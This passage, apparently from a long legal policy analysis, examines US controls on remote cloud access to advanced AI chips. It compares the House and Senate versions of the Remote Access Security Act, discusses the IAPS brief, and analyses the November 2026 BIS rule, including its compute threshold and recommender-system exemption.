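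These results come from simulations of a building that suits the method, because one job takes 90 percent of the AI equipment's power, as it might in a hall leased by a single lab. In a building with hundreds of tenants, no single run would stand out as clearly, and a meter on the main cable couldn't show whose it was. Some legitimate inference could also be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of inference, such as a bulk test of a model, and servers that only read prompts may draw power in a regular cycle much like that of training.

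None of these methods requires the provider to read a customer's files, but they still pose some risk to privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameters of models, and even users' text. Readings taken once a second reveal far less than those from a probe that takes ten million a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier also lost little accuracy when they reduced the detail 256-fold, so a provider could record much less than they did.

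Power records would not help a provider much with the May 2025 statement, because a model for reading X-rays uses power in much the same way as one for reading military satellite photographs. They would be more useful for a rule that covers all training by Chinese companies above some amount, especially where one customer leases whole racks and the provider can meter them separately.

Reinforcement learning would cause difficulty even for a perfectly accurate classifier. Kimpson counts a stretch of time as training only if the chip completes at least one update of the model's parameters. But developers often run the model's attempts at tasks on one group of GPUs and the updates on another, because the two jobs suit different arrangements. The classifier would label the first group's work as inference, even though the training run could not continue without it.

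## The Remote Access Security Act

All the measures so far had to work around BIS's view that renting out a computer is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would make these workarounds unnecessary by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR. The 2018 law now covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of Americans. The bill would add "remote access" to that list.

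The House and the Senate have different versions, and they would give BIS quite different powers.

### The two texts

The U.S. House of Representatives passed its version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. Each bill defines remote access, then adds the term in most places where the 2018 law mentions exports.

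| Part of the definition | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Anything "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" | The same, but only if it is on the Commerce Control List |
| User | Any "foreign person" | A "foreign person of concern" |
| Connection | "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service" | "a cloud infrastructure service" |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
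| Finding the commerce secretary must make | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to them |
| Examples of harmful use | None | Several, after the words "such as by" |

The Senate bill defines foreign persons of concern as the governments of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, anyone under their jurisdiction, and companies with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries. The definition therefore excludes the German carmaker from the table of six customers but covers its subsidiary in Shanghai. It also excludes a company in Cuba or Belarus, although BIS's January 2026 license conditions cover users in both countries.

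The House bill could cover the carmaker itself. But it may miss some Chinese companies, because the 2018 law does not count a company incorporated in the United States as a foreign person. If a Chinese lab rented chips through a Delaware subsidiary, BIS would have to rely on the nationality of the employees who log in. The Senate bill avoids this problem because its coverage depends on the customer's ultimate parent company.

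The two bills also treat users inside the United States differently. The House definition could cover a Chinese student in Boston who rents a GPU in Virginia, because she and the chip are in different places. The Senate definition would exclude both her and a Chinese company's engineers in California.

Neither bill would cover the four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives, as long as they worked inside the data center. Both bills could have applied if the engineers had logged in remotely, even from a nearby hotel.

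The House definition covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A customer who should have realized that it was using a controlled item could therefore fall under the rule even if it didn't know. The bill leaves the standard of proof for crimes unchanged, so negligence would matter mainly for civil penalties. The wording oddly describes the user's state of mind, although the provider would usually need to know whether to apply for a license. The Senate bill has no such phrase, and the power it adds is mostly over "the provision of remote access", which puts the duty on the provider.

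### Whether the listed harms limit the power

The House bill lists no harmful uses, but the Senate bill gives three kinds of example. The first is training a "dual-use" AI model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, carries out automated cyberattacks or evades human control by deception. The second is getting access to tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations. The third is surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights, for example with spyware.

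The phrase "such as by" introduces these examples, so they do not limit BIS to the listed uses. But courts sometimes read a general phrase in light of the examples that follow it, so the retailer in the table could argue that the provision does not cover its product recommendations, which have little in common with spyware.

Its argument would be weak if the finding is about the item. Both bills require the secretary to assess "the use of the item", and the item is the chip. If a single finding about controlled AI chips is enough, BIS could regulate every covered customer who rents them, including the retailer. If the secretary has to make a finding for each kind of use, the retailer would probably not be regulated. The text can support either reading, but the sponsors seem to intend the broader one. A press release from Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces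 Remote Access Security Act* (2025), gives the example of "a Chinese firm" that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips abroad, and does not specify what the firm would do with them.

The Senate's wording, "has demonstrated", is probably a stricter limit than its examples. It suggests that the secretary must point to harm or danger that has already appeared, whereas the House's "could pose" requires only a plausible forecast. The difference may not matter much for AI chips, because Commerce has argued since 2022 that their use in China threatens national security, but it would matter more for a new kind of item.

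The House debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two versions. Representative Baumgartner of Washington, a cosponsor, told the House that its bill defined remote access as access by foreign persons of concern from four countries, and he listed the same kinds of harm as the Senate bill. The text the House passed contains none of these limits. His wording closely follows McCormick's press release.

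### What Congress would leave to BIS

Neither bill sets a licensing threshold, specifies an amount of compute, names a chip or gives BIS a deadline for writing rules. Both would let BIS regulate and license remote access, but BIS would have to decide what access requires a license. It could set the threshold at one rented GPU or at ten thousand.

Leaving the number out of the law makes sense because any fixed threshold goes out of date, and BIS can revise a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute. Congress would still have some oversight, since both bills require the commerce secretary to keep it informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their likely effect on the economy. The House bill specifies that its committees cannot veto a rule.

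The Senate bill would also require Commerce, within a year, to hold a public roundtable with industry and then publish a report on matters such as protecting applicants' privacy, reducing their costs and deciding license applications faster. The bill would end BIS's power over remote access after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The sponsors' slogans still suggest that even small rentals should require a license. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, similarly calls for the law to treat cloud computing just like physical chips. Shipping a single controlled chip to China requires a license, so consistent treatment would mean requiring a license for the Chinese start-up's eight GPUs, and for one GPU rented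 for an afternoon. The bills allow such a rule but do not require it.

### Ordinary software

The main legal objection to the House bill concerns the word "item". According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally takes "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to mean the same as "subject to the EAR". That includes everything in the United States, every American-made item anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items with enough American content or a close enough connection to American technology. Items include software and the many ordinary products that are not on the Commerce Control List, which BIS puts in a leftover category called EAR99.

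The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) would have counted it as remote access when a dentist in Toronto used an American program in her browser to schedule appointments. She would be a foreign person using an item subject to the EAR, over the internet, from somewhere other than where the item is. Commerce could also have added "any other form of access" by regulation.

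Before passing the bill, the House removed the power to add other forms of access and required the secretary to find that the access could pose a serious risk. The dentist is now outside the definition unless the secretary makes that finding about her use of the scheduling program. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this requirement suggests that the bill would not affect every cloud service. Even so, "could" is a low standard, and companies would have little opportunity to contest a finding, because the 2018 law exempts most BIS decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review.

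Wise and two colleagues at Crowell & Moring warn that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance programs, which have rested for nearly twenty years on the assumption that cloud services are not exports. Latham & Watkins describes some of the rulings behind that assumption. In 2011 BIS decided that a provider does not need licenses for its foreign IT staff merely because they can reach customers' controlled data. Since 2016 a company has been able to store unclassified technical data on foreign servers without this counting as an export, if it encrypts the data properly and does not deliberately keep it in a Group D:5 country. The bill would not repeal these rulings, but a new BIS regulation could override parts of them.

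Latham & Watkins advises providers and customers to add protections to new contracts and to plan for losing access while a license application is pending. A German carmaker might have to do this even if BIS never regulated its rentals, because for some time it could not be sure whether BIS would.

The sponsors respond that BIS would choose what to regulate. Huizenga praised the bill for giving every administration "the authority and flexibility" to restrict China's use of advanced AI technology through the cloud. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS could apply its rules to many technologies or only to particular items, users and uses. The sponsors have consistently described AI chips as the target.

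This is a reasonable answer for the dentist. BIS already has equally broad power over shipments, yet most exports don't need a license, and it has no obvious reason to start licensing appointment software. The answer is less reassuring for companies that sell access to advanced AI. In 2026, Commerce used existing powers to tell Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two models, so a broad power can affect a company before BIS publishes any general rule. The Senate's narrower wording protects ordinary customers without relying on BIS's restraint, but it leaves out some ways of using controlled chips.

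### The options in the IAPS brief

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined this trade-off for the Senate committee handling the bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving BIS the power. Using King's low estimate of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents, IAPS calculates that remote access could increase China's supply of advanced compute by about 60 percent. Zakaria's estimates for ChinaTalk are higher for both the rented chips and the rest of China's supply, and imply an increase of about 56 percent.

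IAPS arranges the possible scopes along two scales. One is the range of items covered: only AI chips and computers, anything on the Commerce Control List, or anything subject to the EAR. The other is the range of services covered, using three categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): IaaS, platform as a service (PaaS) and software as a service (SaaS). PaaS customers run their own applications using the provider's tools but do not control the underlying servers or operating systems, while SaaS customers use the provider's finished applications.

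The two scales give nine combinations, and the bills can be placed among them as follows.

| Items covered | IaaS only | IaaS and PaaS | All cloud services, including SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and computers | | | |
| Anything on the Commerce Control List | Senate bill | IAPS's recommendation | The House's 2024 bill |
| Anything subject to the EAR | | | House bill of 2026 |

The text of the 2024 bill published by the U.S. Congress covered the use of a listed item's "functions" over any network connection if that use might pose a serious risk. It therefore covered a broad range of services, but a narrower range of items than the bill the House passed in 2026.

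IAPS finds the Senate's definition of services too narrow. It covers a company that rents bare servers to train a model, but not one that trains the same model through a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS). IAPS also warns that too broad a definition would give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. It therefore recommends adding PaaS and keeping the definition limited to listed items.

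Its proposed wording would define "cloud infrastructure service" to cover both IaaS and PaaS, as NIST defines them, along with "machine learning as a service" and similar managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model". The extra phrase is useful because some managed training is hard to classify. A customer who uploads its own training program is using something like PaaS, while one who only uploads examples to fine-tune the provider's model is closer to using finished software.

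The word "operate" may make the proposal broader than IAPS intends. A customer who uploads a model and runs it on the provider's platform clearly operates it. Someone who sends questions to a hosted model might also be operating it, and the wording would then cover a service usually classed as SaaS. Removing the word would avoid that reading, but the new phrase would then not cover a company that runs its own models on a managed platform.

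Limiting coverage to items on the Commerce Control List also excludes less than one might expect, because the list includes ordinary computers and widely sold encryption software, which BIS controls only lightly. It also includes some of the software engineers use to design chips, and IAPS notes that the bill could affect how BIS treats remote use of such programs. None of the proposals is limited to AI chips and computers, the narrowest option, although the sponsors mostly talk about those.

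### Bare servers, managed training and colocation

Suppose a Chinese lab whose engineers are in Shanghai uses controlled chips in Malaysia, and the commerce secretary has made the necessary finding. The table shows whether BIS could regulate the lab's access under each definition.

| Arrangement | House bill | Senate bill | IAPS wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab leases bare servers | Yes | Probably | Probably |
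| The lab uses managed training | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| The lab owns the chips and rents only the space | Yes | No | No |
| The lab sends data to a contractor, which trains the model | Probably not | No | No |

IAPS assumes that IaaS includes bare servers, as most people in the industry do, but NIST's definition leaves some room for argument. NIST treats IaaS as a form of cloud computing, which it describes as a service that lets customers obtain capacity on demand from a shared pool of machines without dealing with the provider's staff. INF's lease of 32 particular racks in Jakarta does not look much like that. BIS would probably win the argument, because NIST also recognizes "private" clouds for a single organization. But the lease of whole racks is the clearest case the bill is meant to cover, and adding a few words about dedicated servers to the bill would remove the doubt.

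IAPS's change has the most effect on managed training. Under the Senate's wording, a provider might avoid the rule by putting a simple training program between its customers and its servers.

With colocation, a company puts its own machines in someone else's building and pays for space, power, cooling and a network connection. The House definition doesn't depend on who owns the item. A Chinese company that logged in from Shanghai to its own servers in Malaysia would be using them remotely, so BIS could require a license even though nobody is renting out computing. The Senate bill requires a cloud infrastructure service, and a landlord that supplies only space and power doesn't provide one. IAPS's wording doesn't change this.

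The headquarters test narrows that gap, because it already requires a license to send controlled chips to a Chinese company's overseas premises. The gap mostly matters for chips a company obtained earlier, or through an owner whose Chinese connections nobody noticed. If a separate company owns the chips and rents them out, as Megaspeed did to Alibaba, that company is the provider and the Senate bill can apply. The building's landlord would still have no duty under that bill. The House's phrase about providing remote access is vague, so BIS would need to specify whether a landlord's network connection counts.

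None of the definitions deals well with contract training. If the lab sends its data to a company in Singapore and gets back a finished model, only the Singapore company's staff use the chips. The 2024 reporting proposal would have covered such work by an American provider, and the May 2025 guidance covers some of it. The new bills regulate a user's access to an item, so a lab could avoid them by buying a finished model instead of using the chips itself.

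### Where the bill stands

The House first passed a version of the bill, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, 51 to 0. The full House passed it in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had the Senate version.

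Baker McKenzie doubted that the Senate would consider the bill important enough for its regular procedure, but thought it could pass by unanimous consent, a quick process that any one senator can block.

A bill can also pass as part of the defense authorization act, which Congress enacts nearly every year. Lawler tried to attach the Remote Access Security Act to it in June 2026 with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which repeats the House text and adds an annual Pentagon report on the AI used by the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The amendment seems not to have reached the House floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a largely alphabetical list of amendments to the defense bill, goes straight from Langworthy's to Lee's, where Lawler's would normally appear.

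On July 30, Freshfields wrote that the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act was awaiting a vote and mentioned the defense bill as one way to pass it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the House and Senate were still reconciling their defense bills on October 6. The act does not appear to have become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after 2024.

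### What it would add to the November 2026 rule

BIS issued its November rule without waiting for Congress. The rule attaches the license requirement to the chips and targets data centers abroad. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "data centers in third countries", and Wiley describes the rule as covering certain foreign data center activities.

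The bill's most important addition would be power over chips inside the United States. A chip that goes from a factory to a data center in Virginia and stays there is never exported, and renting it to a new tenant is not a transfer within a foreign country. BIS therefore cannot require an ordinary chip license, however large the rental. For example, ByteDance has reportedly rented NVIDIA chips from Oracle in the United States. Under either bill, BIS could require a license when ByteDance's engineers in China log in to those machines. Only the House bill could cover its foreign engineers working elsewhere in the United States.

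This gap has become more awkward since November. If the Chinese AI lab in the table needs a license for its 32 racks in Jakarta, it could look for the same number in Virginia, where it would not need one. An American provider might refuse, but the chip rule would not require it to.

One argument for exempting American data centers is that the US government can gather information about activity there more easily than in Malaysia, and can order a provider to cut off access. But the order would help only if the government learned of a lab's training run before the lab downloaded the model.

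The bill would also strengthen BIS's legal position abroad. In arguing for it, McCormick claimed that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies train models on chips they reach remotely, and FDD Action made nearly the same claim. A company challenging the November rule could quote both. BIS could answer that its rule controls chips, which it has long had the power to do, and that a change in a chip's use is different from a customer logging in. With the bill in force, BIS would not need to make that distinction, because it could require the provider to get a license for the access itself, regardless of when the chips arrived.

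Both bills would also expand the penalties for violating export rules. BIS can already ban an offending company from exporting American items, and the bills would let it ban the company from using them remotely as well. The existing penalty would have little effect on a Chinese lab that exports nothing, but losing access to every cloud that runs on controlled American chips could seriously harm it.

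Neither version requires providers to check who their customers are, although BIS could add that requirement in its regulations. FDD Action considers identity checks necessary to close the loophole. A separate House bill, which still had no title or number in late June 2026, covers such checks. Its sponsors are John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), the bill would require American cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using data centers in the United States to train AI models.

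Reporting suspected misuse would apparently be voluntary. Gottheimer said the bill gives companies the "legal clarity" to report it, which suggests that some now hesitate to disclose what they know about a customer. Voluntary reporting would burden providers less than the mandatory reports Commerce proposed in 2024, and customers would not need a license. But providers would have to decide whether to report a paying customer, possibly for a legal rental. The reports would probably be most useful when a provider is already alarmed, for example because a customer lied about its ownership, and least useful for a large, openly Chinese lab that pays on time.

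## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Section 744.24 of the EAR requires licenses for many of the rentals that earlier measures missed. BIS published it on November 19, 2026, in a 132-page interim final rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers from certain countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term.

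### The conditions

A person needs a license to export or reexport controlled chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if that person knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for a company headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau.

According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph in 3A090. It also covers items in the ".z" paragraphs of other entries. BIS uses these paragraphs for products that are as powerful as the controlled chips but belong in another entry, often because they contain encryption. Without these paragraphs, a company could argue that its GPU servers only had to follow the much lighter encryption rules.

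Foreign companies cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into other products. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content is normally outside the EAR. Morrison Foerster explains that companies may not rely on this exclusion if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a use that section 744.24 restricts. In that case, a Taiwanese firm that assembles servers around American chips has to treat the chips as if it were shipping them on their own.

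"Knowledge" has its usual broad meaning in the EAR and is judged at the time of the transaction. Aivres, which found INF as a tenant before selling the racks to Indosat, would clearly have known enough. A distributor selling to a new data center that has no customers yet might not know enough.

BIS also expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from Group D:5 or Macau owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. This goes further than the license requirement. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority shareholder does not meet the headquarters test, but its supplier still has to look for the shareholder. BIS probably had in mind companies like Megaspeed, whose paperwork showed a Singaporean owner but whose money nobody could fully trace.

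For the rule to apply, the data center must provide "direct or indirect access" to the computing power. "Indirect" should cover a Chinese lab that rents through a reseller or through a local company with three Malaysian directors. BIS also describes the computing power as going "to or for" the customer, and the word "for" may cover a case that the bills in Congress leave open, in which a Chinese lab sends its data to a contractor in Singapore, which trains the model and sends it back. The lab never uses the chips itself, but the contractor uses them for the lab. It is much less clear whether someone who sends questions to a hosted model has indirect access to the chips it runs on.

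The rule's title refers to remote access, and its summary to data centers that "remotely supply" compute, but BIS's description of the control itself does not mention distance. The control would probably cover the case of the four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives, because the data center gave their employer access to the servers regardless of where the engineers sat.

BIS calls compute "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the amount 300 GB200 GPUs provide. The total covers one data center, or several "linked" ones that work as a single system.

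The rule applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau. Because Group D:5 contains more than 20 countries, a Libyan oil company that rented 400 GPUs to process seismic surveys would meet the same test as a Chinese AI lab. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act names only four countries.

The test does not depend on where the customer's staff are. The German carmaker in the table of six customers can rent 5,000 GPUs without a license, even if some of the engineers using them work at a branch office in Shanghai. But if the carmaker has a separate Chinese subsidiary with its own head office in Shanghai, that subsidiary is probably "headquartered" in China. BIS's January 2026 license conditions covered any user located in China, regardless of where the user was headquartered.

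BIS is slightly inconsistent about who counts as a customer, referring to an "entity" headquartered in the listed places in one passage and to "companies" in others. A university is an entity but hardly a company, and Fudan University reportedly took part in the negotiations over INF's racks.

### A license for the chip

Under the rule, a customer's login is still not an export, and the provider does not apply for permission to open an account. The license covers moving the chip or changing who uses it or what it is used for. The customer matters because of what the people handling the chip know about that customer. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, incorrectly describes the rule as treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export.

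BIS calls this a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. Exporters already needed a license to send chips to a Chinese company, and they now also need one to send chips to a Japanese operator that will rent a large number of them to that company.

Licensing the chip has a large advantage abroad because controlled chips remain subject to the EAR even when a foreign company owns them. Foreign providers could avoid BIS's controls on what Americans do by not using American staff, but Indosat and Aolani have to follow section 744.24 even if no American works on the contract.

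The disadvantage is that BIS needs an event to trigger the license requirement. For a new data center with a Chinese tenant waiting, the event is the shipment. If the tenant arrives later, the event is the change of use, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer. The table assumes that every rental exceeds the threshold and that everyone involved knows the facts.

| Situation | License under section 744.24 |
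|---|---|
| A seller ships chips to a Norwegian operator that has already signed a lease with a Chinese AI lab | Necessary for the shipment |
| The operator first rents its chips to a German carmaker and later leases them to the lab | Necessary for the change of use |
| The operator was already serving the lab before November 19, 2026 | Necessary by February 17, 2027 to continue the service |
| A Chinese retailer rents the chips only to recommend products | Not necessary |
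| The lab rents chips in Virginia | Not necessary |

In the second situation, BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", rather than the seller, to obtain the license. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a party that took no part in the original sale. A company that bought used GPUs from a bankrupt operator would have the same duty as the first owner.

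That phrase is less helpful where several companies share a site. Megaspeed owned chips in a building that belonged to Bridge Data Centers and rented the chips to Alibaba. Megaspeed was plainly changing the chips' use. But Bridge owned the data center, so a literal reading of the phrase could include it, although a landlord may not know who its tenant's customers are. The knowledge requirement should protect Bridge in most cases, but less well if Bridge had seen Alibaba's name in a document.

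Other changes are harder to describe as transfers. Suppose a Chinese company bought the German carmaker. The carmaker's 5,000 rented GPUs would then serve a company with a Chinese parent, which seems to meet BIS's description of a data center that "starts providing" compute to such a company. But the same engineers would be running the same programs on the same chips, so it is hard to say what was transferred. A cautious operator would apply for a license anyway, and would contractually require customers to report changes of ownership.

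### Whether it covers data centers in the United States

BIS's descriptions of the rule differ slightly on where the data centers are. The summary refers to "overseas data centers", the press release to data centers in third countries, and the background section to data centers "wherever located". News reports differ too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places the data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, but the rule applies only if the customers come from those countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the rule as applying to data centers anywhere.

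Stan's reading follows the words "wherever located", but in practice the rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because renting them out is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reach the same conclusion and add that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese lab could therefore own chips in Virginia that BIS would be reluctant to let it own in Japan, because the headquarters test for shipments also applies only when chips are exported.

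Outside the United States, "wherever located" means that no country is exempt. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the London company Nscale will have to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance from Norway and Iceland. Both countries are close American allies, and Nscale deals with a ByteDance unit in Singapore called Spring. Neither fact exempts Nscale, because the test is where ByteDance is headquartered.

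American companies operating abroad are not exempt either, although the separate license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, calls this a carve-out for America's largest cloud companies. The carve-out would let Oracle send chips to its own site in Johor, Malaysia, without a license based on the destination. Oracle would still need a license under section 744.24 if the chips were for ByteDance's cluster there.

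### Training, running models and everything else

The May 2025 policy statement applied only to training. In the new rule's summary, BIS again says it aims to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, but the background section refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" them. BIS worries that such models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

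Any use above the threshold triggers the rule unless it falls under the exemption for recommender systems, so a data center does not have to find out whether its Chinese customer is training a model, running one or doing both at once. This avoids the question of whether reinforcement learning is training or inference, which would have been a problem for a rule limited to training.

The rule burdens customers who have little to do with advanced models. A Chinese drug company that simulates molecules on 400 GPUs is over the threshold, and so is a Hong Kong bank that needs 400 to run a downloaded chatbot. BIS could license both, but their providers would have to apply, explain the customer's business to the American government and wait for a review, and some would probably choose other customers instead.

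BIS leaves most ordinary users unrestricted without examining what they do with the chips. All companies from outside Group D:5 and Macau can rent as much as they like, and small customers from those places stay below the threshold. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, the buyer's certificate would have restricted training for companies in India and Poland as well. The recommender exemption is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on how a customer uses the chips.

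### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will want to buy, watch or read. It learns from past behavior, such as clicks and purchases, then scores many products or videos to decide which to show. Large shops and social networks do this for every visitor, so they can need thousands of chips.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". It describes them as the kind used by online retailers and social media companies. The Chinese retailer in the table of six customers, with 1,000 GPUs and a TPP of 40,000,000, clearly benefits, since it would otherwise be well over the threshold. Retraining the recommender on new purchases should be exempt too, because the exemption is for the system as a whole and a recommender that was never retrained would soon be useless.

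BIS's reason for exempting recommendation systems is sound for weapons, since a program that recommends products is not much use for designing a missile. The reason is less convincing for disinformation, which BIS names among the threats that justify the rule, because a social network's recommendation system determines what millions of people see. TikTok's algorithm is one of the best-known examples of the kind of system BIS exempts, and concern about it was part of why Congress passed a law in 2024 to force ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business.

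The exemption is harder to apply when one cluster does several kinds of work. Suppose ByteDance rents 36,000 chips in Malaysia, uses half to recommend videos and trains a language model on the rest. As BIS describes it, the exemption applies to systems and functions, so ByteDance should not be exempt merely because it is a social media company. The 18,000 chips that train the language model would count, and they exceed the threshold many times over.

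It is less obvious whether the other 18,000 chips remain exempt. BIS's reason suggests that they do, since training a language model in the same data center doesn't make the recommender more dangerous. On that reading, the retailer could move 250 of its 1,000 GPUs to a customer-service chatbot without anyone needing a license, because their combined TPP is only 10,000,000. If it moved 400, the total would be 16,000,000, and somebody would have to apply for a license.

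A stricter reading would remove the exemption from the whole cluster as soon as any other work began. That would be easier to enforce, but the retailer would lose the exemption for running even a small chatbot, as many large retailers now do.

Sharing the chips over time is worse for the retailer than dividing them up. If the retailer recommends products on all 1,000 GPUs during the day and trains a language model on them at night, all 1,000 provide restricted computing power for part of the day. TPP measures capacity at a given moment, so the other sixteen hours of exempt use don't reduce the restricted total. The first night of training would also change the use from exempt to restricted, which would be a transfer that needs a license. The retailer could make this transfer by starting a different program, without signing anything or telling the operator.

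The operator would break the rule only if it knew, or avoided knowing. It could ask the retailer to promise in the contract to use the chips only for recommendations and to keep other work on separate machines. Checking that promise would be harder, because the power and telemetry studies described earlier mostly tested ways to distinguish training from inference, and a recommender does both. Recent recommenders also use many of the same neural-network designs as language models, which may make the two harder to tell apart.

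### Dates and license review

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on November 16, 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later. BIS used its authority under the 2018 export control law to skip the usual comment period before a rule takes effect. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may revise the rule afterward. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute across sites.

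Shipments already on their way on November 19 have a short grace period, subject to conditions, which ends on December 21.

Data centers that were already providing more than the threshold to covered customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual way to enforce a license requirement, because exporting without a required license is normally a violation that BIS can punish directly. The likely explanation is that when an existing rental continues, nobody ships the chips, and neither the user nor the use changes. BIS may therefore have doubted that it could call the continued service a violation, so it threatened to withhold future chips instead.

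The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, as Nscale does. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, though it would still need replacement parts, and BIS could add it to the Entity List. If BIS had required a license for the access, it could have set a date after which serving the customer without one was illegal, but it would probably have needed the Remote Access Security Act to do that.

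The recommender exemption seems to apply to existing services as well as new ones, because BIS mentions it immediately after the 90-day requirement. A data center that has been running a Chinese shop's recommender since 2024 should not have to do anything by February.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. This is more lenient than its treatment of ownership. If a Chinese cloud company wants H200s for its own data center in Japan, BIS presumes that it will deny the license. If the same company rents the same number of H200s from a Japanese operator, the operator gets a case-by-case review. The difference makes some sense, since BIS can attach conditions to the operator's license and the operator can cut the customer off. But the rule falls short of the principle in the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act that a company that can't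 buy the chips shouldn't be able to rent them.

BIS also warned foreign governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of older data centers that Chinese companies had been using remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable" and says operators should now assess enforcement risk, among other things. Whether BIS is right matters to anyone who served a Chinese lab before November 2026, because a license granted in February would not excuse a violation in 2025.

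For ordinary rentals, the operators have a strong defense in BIS's 2009 opinion. Wiley concludes that before the new rule, American export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license. The May 2025 policy statement also suggests that BIS did not believe large rentals to Chinese companies already needed a license, since it called for licenses only where somebody knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

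BIS's position is stronger where the Chinese company received the chips itself. Its guidance of May 31, 2026 addressed Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. According to the legal alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), the license requirement for these subsidiaries dates from November 17, 2023, and BIS considers it to have remained in full force. Companies had found the requirement's status ambiguous since May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian subsidiary that bought chips during that period and let its Chinese parent use them remotely might face penalties for the purchase, regardless of whether the remote use was legal.

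According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the guidance still let genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the EAR keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". An operator that relied on those words could reasonably object if BIS later treated its continued use of the chips as a violation. It would have less reason to object to the new 90-day deadline, since BIS had warned that the permission might end.

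### Reactions and early effects

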